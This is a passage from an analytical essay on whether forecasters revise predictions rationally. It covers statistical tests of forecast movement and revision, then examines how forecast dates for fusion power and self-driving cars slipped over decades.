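| 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.30 |

The forecaster has changed their mind a good deal and ended up less certain than at the start. An average excess well above zero across many such paths would point to overreaction, but this one path proves little. Once the outcome is known, total movement will be 0.38 if the event happens and 0.58 if it doesn't. Rational forecasts that start at 0.2 have an average total movement of 0.16. Since movement can't be negative, that average allows it to reach 0.58 in up to 28% of cases.

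Augenblick and Rabin's simplest test rejects rationality with 95% confidence when a forecast that starts at 50% reaches a total movement of 5, which would take about 31 swings between 30% and 70%. A bound on the variance lowers the threshold to 2.69, and their simulations suggest that the true threshold is closer to 1.31, or about eight swings.

There is no matching threshold for too little movement. A forecast that falls from 20% to zero in tiny steps has almost no movement, but this is what usually happens when an event has a small, constant chance of occurring at any time before a deadline. Almost all the expected movement comes from the rare cases in which the event happens and the forecast jumps to 100%. So the test can identify a wildly erratic forecaster from a single question, but not a sluggish one.

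The test also requires more than the forecast dates. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of expected values, however erratic, can be likely for some rational forecaster, because a move from 2040 to 2060 may be large or small depending on how uncertain the forecaster was. For a rational forecaster predicting a date, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in the variance, so applying the test would require a full distribution with each forecast.

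### Testing whether one revision predicts another

In its simplest form, Nordhaus's test for a trend in revisions is a regression:

this revision = a + b × previous revision + error

A rational forecaster's revisions should give a and b of about zero. A positive b means that revisions tend to continue in the same direction, and a negative b means that they tend to reverse. Nordhaus calls forecasts weakly efficient if past revisions predict neither later revisions nor the final error. The condition is weak because it ignores all other information, so forecasters could meet it while missing widely reported news.

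Nordhaus's test and Augenblick and Rabin's movement test detect different errors. The movement test detects a tendency to drift back toward 50%, as happens when people give too much weight to the latest news or neglect what they knew before. Nordhaus's test is probably better at detecting an overreaction that the forecaster corrects in the next period. A forecaster who repeatedly moves from 50% to 75% violates the martingale property but passes the movement test, because 2p − 1 is zero at 50%.

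Coibion and Gorodnichenko turned the idea into a measure of how slow a group is. *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process* (2010), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2015, compares the error in a group's average forecast with the latest revision of that average. In one of its models, a share λ of the forecasters learn nothing new in each period and keep their old forecasts, while the rest move to the best available forecast. The average therefore covers a share 1 − λ of the distance to the best forecast and leaves a share λ still to go:

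outcome − average forecast = [λ ÷ (1 − λ)] × latest revision + unpredictable error

If half the forecasters update each time, the coefficient is 1, so when the average forecast rises by one point, the outcome tends to be one point above the new average. If everyone updates, the coefficient is zero. A second model, in which all forecasters update constantly but receive noisy information, gives the same equation, with λ as the weight they keep on their old forecasts.

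In both models, every individual is rational, but the average still moves in a predictable direction because no one has all the information that the group holds collectively. The median of a survey, or the Metaculus crowd forecast, could therefore trend in one direction without any forecaster having made a mistake.

### What the tests have found

Averages of economic forecasts move too slowly. Nordhaus's correlations, nearly all of them positive, had already suggested this, and Coibion and Gorodnichenko found the same for inflation forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2010. Their estimate implies that forecasters update every six to seven months, which corresponds to a coefficient of 1 to about 1.3. In the noisy-information model, this means new information gets less than half the weight it should get. Pooled forecasts of five economic quantities in 12 industrialised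 countries since 1989 gave almost the same coefficient.

But the slowness varied with events. It shrank after a few quarters of recession, and professional forecasters showed little of it just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which everyone noticed at once. It grew from the mid-1980s, as the US economy became more stable. If technology forecasters behave similarly, they should respond fairly promptly to a famous demonstration, but make a long run of late revisions in response to a gradual improvement that few people follow.

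In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017) ran the same kind of regression on individual professional forecasters and on the consensus. They found that individuals typically overreacted, while the consensus underreacted.

Individual forecasters can overreact to new information even while their average forecast underreacts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the quantity to be forecast has risen by 10 points and that each forecaster sees a separate, noisy measure of the rise. Given the noise, a rational forecaster would raise their forecast by 40% of the measured rise, but everyone raises theirs by 50%, so each person overreacts. Across the group, the noise cancels and the average measured rise is close to 10 points, so the average forecast rises by only five. The pooled measurements would have justified a rise of almost 10.

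If AI forecasts follow this pattern, survey medians could lag behind the evidence while well-known individuals overshoot it. The catch-up reading would then apply to the surveys and the slip-back reading to the individuals. However, economic forecasters see results every few months and can learn from them, which AGI forecasters can't.

Individual forecasts of political events also moved too much. Augenblick and Rabin tested forecasts that more than 3,000 people made of nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. People who changed their forecasts a lot for one event tended to do so for others. Price movement on the betting exchange Betfair nearly matched the fall in uncertainty once Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid back-and-forth changes that looked like trading noise. Forecasts by an algorithm that estimates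 each team's chance of winning during baseball games moved slightly too little.

Whether people react too much or too little also depends on how informative the news is. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) asked 500 people how likely it was that a card they were shown had come from each of two decks. The decks were equally likely before the draw, and the researchers varied how much the decks differed. If diamonds made up 90% of one deck and 10% of the other, someone shown a diamond should have given the first deck a 90% chance. If the shares were 52% and 48%, they should have given it a 52% chance.

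People overreacted when the right answer was below about 64% and underreacted when it was above. On the fitted curve, they answered about 83% when the right answer was 90%, and about 53% when it was 52%. The second error is only about one percentage point, but it means they treated the card as more than one and a half times as informative as it was. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. People who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors in both directions.

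The same economists then looked at markets, where the strength of the news is unknown. They used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in, because news is usually weaker evidence about a distant outcome than about a near one. In options on the S&P 500 share index and in a sports betting market with more than 20,000 events, prices moved too much when the outcome was far off and too little when it was close, though ice hockey was a partial exception. Option prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk. But Augenblick and Lazarus (2022), in *Restrictions on Asset-Price Movements Under Rational Expectations*, found that only implausibly strong risk aversion could make the movement in those options rational, and that in many cases no amount was enough under the stricter version of their test.

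These results don't establish whether AI forecasters respond too little or too much to new systems, because people disagree about how informative demonstrations are. If a new system is strong evidence about when AGI will arrive, the card experiment suggests that forecasters will respond too little and have to revise again in the same direction. If it is impressive but weak evidence about a date 20 years off, they will probably respond too much. The researchers in the experiment could calculate the right answer from the number of diamonds, but no one can calculate it for Gato.

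The most direct evidence on forecasting platforms comes from *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an informal analysis of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. If the crowd forecast rose one day, it was on average more likely to fall the next. The writer attributes this to noise on questions with few forecasters, where one odd prediction can shift the median until others correct it. On the questions with the most predictions, changes instead had a slight tendency to continue in the same direction, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 between one day's change and the next. At that rate, a ten-point rise would predict only about one further point. The writer had to "torture the data" to find this trend and isn't fully convinced it exists.

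An analysis of daily changes could still miss a slow drift over years, which is the kind that matters for AGI dates. Analysts can also create a drift by measuring changes on the wrong scale. Forecasters often convert probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), so that moves near 0% and 100% count for more. But as a commenter on the Metaculus analysis proves, the log-odds of a rational forecast can drift predictably even though its probability doesn't. If a forecast of 80% is equally likely to go to 70% or 90%, its expected probability stays at 80%, but its expected log-odds rise from 1.39 to 1.52.

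### Why one unresolved question can't settle it

A rational forecaster who faces a constant hazard rate will say in 2000, 2010 and 2020 that the technology is 30 years away. So will someone who repeats an old estimate without thinking about the question. Until the technology arrives, their published forecasts are identical, so no statistical test can tell them apart.

Even a record of probabilities for a fixed year can be misleading. Suppose a forecaster's chance of AGI by 2030 rises from 10% to 20%, then 30%, then 40%. The squared changes add up to 0.03, and p(1 − p) rises by 0.15, from 0.09 to 0.24, so the excess movement is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. A positive excess is usually a sign of overreaction, though most people would call this forecaster sluggish. The climb might be a slow response to strong evidence, an overreaction to weak evidence, or a correct response to surprising news.

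Augenblick and Rabin advise against using the standard statistical version of their test unless the data contain a total movement of at least 3. A rational forecast that starts at 50% produces 0.25 of movement on average by the time the outcome is known, so reaching 3 takes about a dozen questions. If the forecasts start at 10%, it takes more than 30. Clements recommended pooling for economic forecasts, but pooling helps only if the questions are reasonably independent. Questions about AI milestones aren't independent if their forecasts all move after the same model release.

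A historian who studies only technologies that beat expectations will find one late upward revision after another, even if every forecaster gave the starting estimate the weight it deserved. For example, a forecaster might start with an estimate of the yearly rate of progress and give it the same weight as four years of data. If the true rate is ten points higher and the yearly figures are accurate, the estimate will have risen by a total of 2 points after one year, 3.3 after two, 4.3 after three and 5 after four. Every revision is upward, and after four years the estimate has closed only half the gap. If the true rate is ten points lower, the estimate will fall just as slowly, but the historian's sample leaves out such cases.

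## Fusion power: dates that kept receding

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, usually those of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. The fuel has to be hotter than 50 million degrees. Most programmes confine it with magnets in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak, while others compress a small pellet of it with lasers.

A date for "fusion" can refer to any of three events: an experiment that releases more energy than it took to heat the fuel, a demonstration plant that supplies a grid, or a commercial plant that an electricity company would choose to buy. The first happened in December 2022, and the other two had not happened by late 2026.

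### What fusion scientists wrote

Takeda and colleagues found their 45 publications by searching three academic databases for fusion terms combined with phrases such as "years away" and "realistic", and by following up references. They converted each remark about timing into a number of years, taking the middle of any range. If it was unclear whether a remark referred to the first plant to supply a grid or the first commercial plant, they judged from the context. They then fitted a straight line and a curve to each group.

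The headline figures match the curve for the first plant. The study appeared in 2023, so "30 years ago" means about 1993. The figures convert to dates as follows.

| Year | Years away | Expected date | Slip rate since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 19.3 | 2012 | |
| 2003 | 28.3 | 2031 | 1.9 |
| 2013 | 27.8 | 2041 | 0.95 |
| 2023 | 17.8 | 2041 | 0 |

The expected date of fusion power moved 19 years later in the first decade and almost ten years later in the second, then held steady in the third. Over the full 30 years, the date slipped by an average of 0.95 years per year, very close to the rate of 1 implied by the joke that fusion is always the same number of years away. According to the study, the joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking", but only the forecasts from the last decade support that.

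The straight lines look more encouraging, but neither slope is statistically distinguishable from zero. Each line explains less than 8% of the variation, while the curves, a parabola for the first plant and a cubic for the commercial one, explain 34% and 45%. In the straight-line fits, the predicted wait fell by 0.25 years per calendar year for the first plant and by 0.43 for the commercial plant. Adding 1 to each slope gives slip rates of 0.75 and 0.57. (One sentence of the paper swaps the two slopes, but its regression table and list of quotations both support the order given here.)

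The early part of the first-plant curve depends on a remark from 1989, "Fusion energy was 10 or 20 years away", which is the only first-plant figure from before 2000. Because the remark is in the past tense, it may describe an older expectation. Without it, the slope of the straight line steepens from −0.25 to −0.57 and becomes statistically significant, and the slip rate drops to 0.43. The collection therefore isn't enough to establish that the date receded rapidly in the 1990s.

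The commercial figures have a different weakness, since 11 of the 26 come from versions of the joke. Takeda and colleagues counted these because they assumed that anyone who repeats the joke shares the sentiment. The number in the joke was 25 or 30 years in 1986, 50 in every version from 1996 to 2011, 40 in 2014 and 2015, and 30 from 2018 to 2020. Some of the apparent return of confidence therefore comes from a change in which version people repeated.

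The collection also lists old targets as new forecasts. One entry for 2005 puts a first plant 20 years away, based on an article by Stephen Dean, who had chaired the committee behind a 1976 US fusion plan. The conference version of the article, *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004), describes a 2025 target that an advisory panel had recommended in 1990. The government had since dropped that target, and Dean wrote that US policy had no timetable for fusion.

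The speakers also changed over time. Many of the quotations from the 2020s come from articles about private companies, which barely feature in the earlier ones, so part of the shortening may be due to the later speakers being more optimistic.

### The American dates

Official US dates form a better series, because officials had to keep justifying the same programme to Congress. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), written for the Congressional Research Service, traces these dates through four decades of committee reports.

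| When officials gave the date | Date for a demonstration plant |
|---|---|
| Before 1974 | Mid-1990s |
| 1974 | Late 1990s at the earliest |
| 1976 | 2005 to 2010, on the budget the administration preferred |
| 1980 | 2000, set by an act of Congress |
| 1984 | "Practical fusion power" 40 to 50 years off, so 2024 to 2034 |
| 1990 | 2025 |
| After 1995 | None |

From the early 1970s to 1990, the date slipped by about 30 years in less than 20, a slip rate well above 1. Turchi (2022), drawing on 60 years in the field, writes in *Fusion power's future* that when the programmes were ten years old the reactor was ten years away, when they were 20 it was 20 years away, and so on. That is a slip rate of 2. The invented forecaster with a falling hazard rate had the same slip rate, so it need not be irrational. Turchi's pattern fits the official dates fairly well up to 1990, when the US programme was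 39 years old and its target was 35 years away. It doesn't fit the recent figures, since the programme is now about 75 years old and few forecasters expect to wait another 75.

Some of these revisions came from funding decisions. In 1976 the administration chose a slower, cheaper programme, which delayed the projected date by about a decade. Congress called the slippage unacceptable, added money and again asked for a date in the late 1990s. A plot of the dates would show the forecast moving later and then earlier, although neither change came from new knowledge about fusion.

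### Whether missing money excuses the forecasts

Supporters of fusion often reply that governments never paid for the programmes behind the early dates. Their best evidence is *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the US Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA). It has five schedules, called Logics, each with its own level of funding.

| Logic | Pace | Demonstration plant | Total cost in 1978 dollars |
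|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research | "Might never be built" | |
| II | Moderate growth | About 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Up to Logic IV, a faster programme costs slightly less in total because it has fewer years of running costs, but it needs much more money each year. In 1979 officials told Congress that getting a plant in 1995 or in 2000 would cost about the same in total, $12 billion in 1981 dollars. The earlier date would have required more than $1 billion in the peak year, and the later one $700 million.

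Congress wrote the 2000 date into law in 1980 and then didn't appropriate the money. By Rowberg's yearly figures, magnetic fusion received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars from 1978 to 1998, less than a third of what Logic III required. Funding soon fell short of Logic II as well, which called for $573 million in 1987. Congress provided about $200 million that year, in the same dollars. Actual spending most resembled Logic I, for which the planners had given no date.

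Anyone who counts the 1998 date as a miss of 28 years so far is therefore blaming the engineers for a decision that Congress made. If we exclude such conditional dates, we lose much of the best-known evidence that fusion experts were biased.

Even so, the plan might not have worked. The planners estimated that an experimental reactor that reliably produced net electricity would cost $0.8 billion. ITER, the large international tokamak under construction in France, won't produce any electricity, yet the estimated cost of Europe's share alone has reached €25.8 billion (Feore 2026, *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*). Prices have risen roughly fivefold since 1978, which explains only a small part of the difference. International management explains some more, but the planners were probably far too optimistic about cost. On a fixed budget, underestimating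 the cost also means underestimating the time needed.

Fusion projects that were funded also ran late. Congress paid for the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, but Rowberg notes that the experiments meant to prove fusion's feasibility there kept being delayed. The National Ignition Facility, a giant laser in California, had generous funding from the nuclear weapons programme. In 2004 Dean gave its goal as igniting a fuel pellet around 2010, but it didn't succeed until December 2022, 18 years later instead of six. One laser and one tokamak are a small sample, but they are the closest thing to a test of the argument that fusion was late for lack of money, and they count against it.

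The cuts also depended partly on the forecasts. Rowberg thinks the realisation in the 1980s that a plant was still several decades off was a turning point in how Congress treated the programme. Falling oil prices and pressure on federal spending mattered as well. If later dates lead to smaller budgets, which delay fusion further, anyone forecasting when it will actually arrive has to allow for that. Officials who promised a plant by 2000 without mentioning money were too optimistic, even if their engineers' conditional estimates were sound.

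### ITER's schedule

ITER is designed to release at least ten times as much fusion power as goes into heating its fuel. In the 2012 European road map, a demonstration plant follows ITER, so a delay to ITER tends to delay the plant.

The ITER project was late before construction began. The idea dates from 1985, and the partners were due to decide on construction in 1998. In 2004, according to Dean, they were still hoping to agree on a site. A 2016 schedule then put the first plasma (ionised gas in the machine) in December 2025. In 2024 the managers replaced that schedule with the current one. ITER (2024) compares the two, and the last column of the table below converts the changes to slip rates.

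| Milestone | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule | Slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025 | 2034 | 1.1 |
| Full magnetic energy | 2033 | 2036 | 0.4 |
| Fusion with deuterium alone | About 2035 | 2035 | 0 |
| Fusion with deuterium and tritium | 2035 | 2039 | 0.5 |

The delay ranges from zero to nine years, depending on the row. Physics World's *ITER fusion reactor hit by massive decade-long delay and €5bn price hike* leads with the first row, where the comparison is weakest. The 2025 event was to be a brief, low-energy test of an incomplete machine, while the 2034 event begins 27 months of research with a more complete one. The last row, where the date slipped four years over eight years, is the fairest measure of progress toward a power plant because a plant would burn the same fuel.

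Part of the delay was bad luck. World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline to be submitted in June* lists the COVID-19 pandemic, faulty joints in the vacuum vessel and cracks in the thermal shield's pipes. ITER's Alain Becoulet also includes "unrealistic plans" among the causes in his slides. Unlike the pandemic, which nobody could have foreseen in 2016, unrealistic plans set dates that were too early from the start.

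So far the new schedule is holding. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that workers had installed the sixth of the tokamak's nine modules almost six months early. The seventh followed in November, and *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026), from the Chinese news site 观察者网, reported that assembly was still six months ahead, with the last two modules due by mid-2027. This is the first sign in the record of an ITER date moving earlier, but six months is a small lead when the main experiments are still 13 years away.

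### Whether successful experiments moved the dates

In the mid-1990s the Princeton tokamak and the Joint European Torus (JET) in England each briefly produced more than 10 million watts of fusion power. The best of the large tokamaks released about 0.6 times as much power as went into heating the fuel. A working reactor would need a ratio above ten.

Takeda and colleagues' quotations don't show the turn in expectations for commercial fusion that they link to experiments of the late 1990s. Every forecast they quote from 1996 to 2005 put commercial fusion at least 47 years away, compared with 40 or 50 years in 1992. Their curve of expected waits peaks in 2001 because it has to turn down somewhere between the long waits of those years and the shorter ones after 2015. The curve for the first plant kept rising until 2006.

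The US reduced its support for fusion even as results improved. Congress cut the fusion budget from $365 million in 1995 to $225 million in 1997, had the Princeton machine shut down, and withdrew from ITER in 1998. The Department of Energy gave up its 2025 target. *Reflections on Fusion's History* (Conn, 1999) concludes that outside events caused all the programme's major upturns and downturns, and that scientific achievements were never enough to bring a large and lasting rise in support.

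Forecasters may also have had good reason not to react. The large tokamaks were built to produce results like these, so a forecaster who expected the results had little to revise. The 1976 plan had the Princeton machine starting up in 1981 as the first to burn deuterium and tritium. Compared with that plan, the success came more than ten years late, which is a reason to move the forecast date of a power plant later.

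In the ignition shot of December 2022, a fusion reaction for the first time released more energy than the lasers had delivered to the fuel. But powering the lasers took far more energy than the reaction released. No one has yet built a reactor that generates more power than it consumes (nuclear-news, *Tenders opened for nuclear fusion programme*, 2026).

Forecasters seem to have been only mildly surprised. On Metaculus' *When will a fusion reactor reach ignition?*, the median forecast was March 2024, with a 25% chance of ignition by September 2022. The snapshot is undated, but it probably predates the shot, since those numbers would make little sense afterward. If so, ignition came about 15 months before the median and well inside the expected range. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as ambiguous, so even for this milestone the forecasts can't be scored cleanly.

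A second Metaculus question asks when a fusion plant of at least 100 megawatts will first start supplying electricity. Around the end of 2024, its median was December 2040, with the middle half of the distribution running from 2033 to 2053. In a later snapshot, the median was November 2041. Both snapshots postdate ignition, so they can't show whether the forecast jumped immediately afterwards. But if ignition did bring the date closer, the date was moving later again within a few years. Both medians are also almost the same as the 2041 date that Takeda and colleagues derived from publications that nearly all predate ignition. The two sources use different people and definitions, so comparing them could miss a lasting change of a few years, but would be unlikely to miss one of ten or more.

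Company dates hardly moved either. In an industry survey earlier in 2022, three out of four companies already expected to generate power during the 2030s. In the week of the ignition announcement, the Financial Times (2022) quoted a board member of the Canadian company General Fusion, who saw "a real shot" at a commercial plant within about a decade.

### Targets and forecasts in late 2026

Private companies give much earlier dates for fusion power than public programmes do. According to The Japan Times (2024), many start-ups say that a plant will deliver power to a grid as early as 2031 to 2035. The American company Helion has pledged to start producing electricity for Microsoft by 2028. Such pledges need careful wording. On the prediction market *Will Helion's Polaris fusion reactor produce net electricity by Jan 1st, 2025?*, one trader pointed out that Helion's test machine could return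 more energy to its capacitors than it put into the fuel and still use more power than it made, once cooling and other loads were included.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which is building a tokamak called SPARC in Massachusetts, has the most money. In July 2026, it announced another $1 billion, for a total of $4 billion (Commonwealth Fusion Systems, 2026). *Less Than 10 Years?* (Tyler August, 2026) reported that the company had applied to connect a plant to the grid in the 2030s. But SPARC hadn't yet produced net energy in August 2026, when *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), a post on the company's blog, explained why the company expected it to.

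The companies' collective target has stayed in the 2030s since at least 2021, a slip rate of about 0. This is weak evidence of good forecasting, because the companies could fall years behind without having to change a target that spans a decade. Excitement about private fusion has run ahead of events before. *Prediction* (Heimer, December 2015) forecast that the private sector would engineer a breakthrough in 2016. The forecast was too vague to score, and no fusion plant reached the grid that year.

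People without a fusion company to fund give later dates. At the end of 2024, Metaculus forecasters gave only about a one-in-four chance of a 100-megawatt fusion plant by mid-2033, when many start-ups hope to be selling power. The blog post *Plan To Build First Commercial Fusion Reactor* (2025) considers the 2040s or even the 2050s more likely than Commonwealth's target of the early 2030s. The Belfer Center's *Notes on the Recent Hype about Imminence of Commercial Fusion Energy* (2024), updated in January 2026, rejects publicity suggesting that commercial fusion will arrive within 10 to 20 years.

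Governments have become more careful about what they promise. Britain aims to have its STEP plant running by 2040, and in November 2026 it was still seeking partners for the fuel system, the controls and the integration of the whole plant. The European Commission's strategy of December 2026 sets a deadline of 2034, which Feore reports is for the rules and financing that would let companies build the first commercial plants, not for generating electricity. Helion's 2028 target is the first of these that could be missed.

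## Self-driving cars: forecasts before and after the first demonstrations

Self-driving cars already carry paying passengers, but how late they arrived depends on what each forecaster meant by "self-driving". Some meant driver assistance, in which the car steers while a person watches the road (Level 2 on the industry's scale). Others meant a car that needs no driver within a limited area, such as a taxi in one city (Level 4), or a car that can drive itself anywhere (Level 5). In January 2026, Brooks noted that no company claimed to have reached Level 5.

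### The races and the first forecasts

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held three races for driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first, a desert race in 2004. A Stanford car called Stanley won the second, also in the desert, in 2005. The third, in November 2007, covered 60 miles among other traffic, and six of the 35 teams that initially took part finished. CBS News' *Are You Ready For Cars Driving Themselves?* reported that one vehicle nearly drove into a building and another parked itself in a stranger's carport.

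Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team and later Google's self-driving project, was enthusiastic but gave distant dates. After the 2005 race, he told PBS NOVA that cars would certainly have the technology within 50 years and that it was "amazingly close". In February 2007, CNNMoney (2007) quoted him saying it "might take 20 years", and Autoblog (2007) reported his forecast of cars that drive people around by 2030. After the third race, Planetizen's *Are Driverless Cars Finally Here?* (2007) reported that he thought engineers could build a car within five years that worked reliably in a few settings, such as expressways and car parks.

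In January 2008, General Motors planned to have driverless cars on the road around 2018. Thrun told CBS News that this was technically attainable, but he wasn't confident that the cars would be in showrooms within a decade because of regulations.

The races also improved the tools. *Progress in Self-Driving Vehicles* describes a spinning laser sensor that took more than a million distance readings per second, and detailed maps that helped cars anticipate where other vehicles would go. Google began its own programme in 2009.

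### Company targets and independent forecasts

Most of the targets below from 2012 to 2017 come from Driverless Future's *Autonomous car forecasts*, a list of dated statements. The second Google target comes from the World Economic Forum's *The move to a driverless future* (2015). Quartz's *A timeline of when self-driving cars will be on the road* and MIT Technology Review's *2021 May Be the Year of the Fully Autonomous Car* explain what Toyota and Ford meant.

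| Statement | Company | Target | What would count as arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 | General Motors | About 2018 | A driverless mode, first on highways |
| October 2012 | Google | 2018 at the latest | A driverless car on the market |
| August 2013 | Nissan | 2020 | A car for sale that drives itself in city traffic |
| October 2014 | Tesla | 2019 or 2020, plus two to three years for approval | A car whose owner can sleep on the way |
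| December 2014 | Google | 2017 to 2020 | Commercial driverless cars |
| September 2015 | Tesla | 2018, plus one to three years for approval | A fully autonomous car |
| October 2015 | Toyota | 2020 | Highway driving, including lane changes |
| August 2016 | Ford | 2021 | Taxi and delivery fleets without steering wheels |
| August 2016 | nuTonomy | 2018 | A commercial taxi service in Singapore |
| October 2017 | Nvidia | 2021 | Fully autonomous cars on the road, with legal issues settled |
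| April 2019 | Tesla | 2020 | More than a million driverless taxis |
| April 2025 | Tesla | End of 2025 | Sleeping on the way, in many US cities |

People who were not selling cars gave later dates. The last row comes from *Scenarios for the Deployment of Automated Vehicles in Europe* (2025), which treated 2045 as an unusually optimistic expert's forecast.

| Statement | Forecaster | Date | What would count as arrival |
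|---|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Thrun | 2027 to 2030 | Cars that drive people around |
| September 2012 | Expert members of the IEEE, an engineers' association | 2040 | Up to 75% of all vehicles |
| February 2013 | Robert Hartwig, Insurance Information Institute | 2028 to 2032 | Truly autonomous vehicles in general use on US roads |
| January 2018 | Brooks | 2032 or later | A taxi service in one major US city, with any pick-up point |
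| March 2025 | One expert in the European study | 2045 | The first Level 5 cars |

Many forecasts made around 2015 to 2018 put self-driving cars only a few years away, partly because time had passed while the target dates moved little. In 2008 General Motors was aiming for about 2018, and in 2017 Nvidia was aiming for 2021. Although these are different companies, the target moved only about three years in nine, a slip rate of about 0.3.

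Between October 2014 and September 2015, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, moved his target date for an approved, fully autonomous car about two years earlier, a slip rate of roughly −2.

In July 2018, the consultancy BDO averaged the industry's forecasts. According to Workplace Insight's *Driverless vehicles will be on our roads within three years* (2018), carmakers' dates averaged about 2 a.m. on 11 June 2021, and those of ride-hailing firms and suppliers averaged midnight on 14 March 2020. These averages mix forecasts for highway assistance with forecasts for city taxis, so they aren't accurate even to the year.

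### Postponement

In 2019 Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, postponed its driverless launch in San Francisco past the end of the year. Its chief executive, Dan Ammann, said it first had to increase its test miles significantly, according to Emerj. *Self-driving car revolution is coming, but slowly* (Schreiber, 2023) quotes the technical chief of a parts supplier, who admitted that progress had fallen short of what was expected in about 2018, when many cars were forecast to largely drive themselves by 2025.

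In December 2014 Chris Urmson, who ran Google's project after Thrun, expected commercial cars between 2017 and 2020. A few months later he was urging his team to make them mainstream before his son's driving test, due in four and a half years, according to ITPro's *Self-driving cars will be on the roads by 2020*. After he left Google to run a start-up, he predicted services "in certain communities" within five years, as Insurance Thought Leadership's *When Will the Driverless Car Arrive?* reported. By June 2019 he expected them in a handful of cities in five to ten years, and everywhere in 30 to 50, according to Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?*. Between the first and last of these forecasts, four and a half years apart, the midpoint for early services moved from about 2018 to about 2026, a slip rate of about 1.8.

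Musk postponed his dates by smaller steps and more often. He has repeatedly promised that owners will be able to sleep while the car drives, so his forecasts for that are the easiest to compare. In October 2014 he expected it in five or six years, and in May 2017 in about two, which moved the date slightly earlier, from 2020 to 2019. In April 2025 he expected it by the end of that year. In the 7.9 years between the 2017 and 2025 forecasts, the date moved about 6.6 years later, a slip rate of 0.83. In most of the years between, he forecast some version of full autonomy for the same year or the next.

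Tesla's forecasts were most accurate for driver assistance. In October 2014 Musk said that a Tesla would be able to handle most highway driving the next year, and the company released Autopilot for highways in October 2015. Tesla did not open an autonomous taxi service until June 2025, in Austin, with an employee on board to monitor safety. By November 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida, although car owners who use the software it sells must still watch the road.

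### From a 60-mile race to a taxi service

A car can finish a demonstration and still be hundreds of times too dangerous to sell. Suppose that a car is equally likely to have a serious failure at any point, and that it averages m miles between failures. Its chance of completing a 60-mile course without one is

e^(−60/m)

Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google's project, reports that its cars had 841 fewer crashes with injuries over 271 million miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). By those figures, human drivers would have had about 1,026 such crashes (841 ÷ 0.82), or one every 264,000 miles, while Waymo's cars had about 185, or one every 1.5 million miles.

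| Miles between serious failures | Chance of finishing 60 miles | Serious failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 37% | 16,667 |
| 1,000 | 94% | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 100 |
| 264,000 (human drivers, injury crashes) | 99.98% | 3.8 |
| 1.5 million (Waymo, injury crashes) | 99.996% | 0.7 |

Spectators at a race couldn't tell apart the cars described in the last four rows of the table. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles would usually finish, but it would have to become 264 times more reliable to match human drivers, which takes about eight doublings. If reliability doubled every year, a car with that record in 2007 would have matched human drivers around 2015. If it doubled every two years, that would have happened around 2023. A forecaster who correctly judges how good a demonstration is can therefore still be wrong about the date by many years if they misjudge the rate of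 improvement.

Proving that a car is safe enough takes even longer. Americans drive about three trillion miles a year, and CBS News put annual traffic deaths at roughly 42,000, so there is about one death every 71 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its car does better, a company would need to drive about three times that distance, or 214 million miles, without a death. A hundred test cars that each drove 100,000 miles a year would need 21 years. In practice, a company has to start carrying passengers before it can collect that much evidence, and each change to the software makes the earlier miles less relevant.

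### Three rounds of industry experts

The consultancy McKinsey has surveyed industry leaders every two years since 2021. *What's next for autonomous vehicles?* reports the first survey, which covered 75 executives at carmakers, suppliers, software firms and start-ups. They expected private cars to drive themselves on some highways by 2024 or 2025, and respondents from start-ups gave earlier dates than those from established companies. *Autonomous vehicles moving forward* (2023) and *Where to next?* (2025) report the next two surveys.

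| Milestone | 2021 round | 2023 round | 2025 round | Slip rate, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis at large scale | 2026 or later | 2029 or 2030 | 2030 | 0 to 0.5 |
| City pilots of private cars that drive themselves | | 2030 | 2032 | 1 |
| Driverless trucks | 2026 or later | 2031 | 2032 | 0.5 |

The taxi row gives two dates for 2023 because that year's article gives 2030, while the 2025 article lists the earlier round's forecast as 2029. On average across all milestones, dates slipped by two to three years between the first two rounds and by one to two years between the next two. The slip rate therefore fell from 1–1.5 to 0.5–1.

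Forecasts kept slipping to later dates even as driverless services grew. By the third round, passengers were taking more than 450,000 driverless taxi rides a week in the United States and 250,000 in China. Respondents were forecasting a global rollout at "large scale", which has no fixed threshold. The first round's date of 2026 now looks about right for the leading US cities, but it was too early for most of the world.

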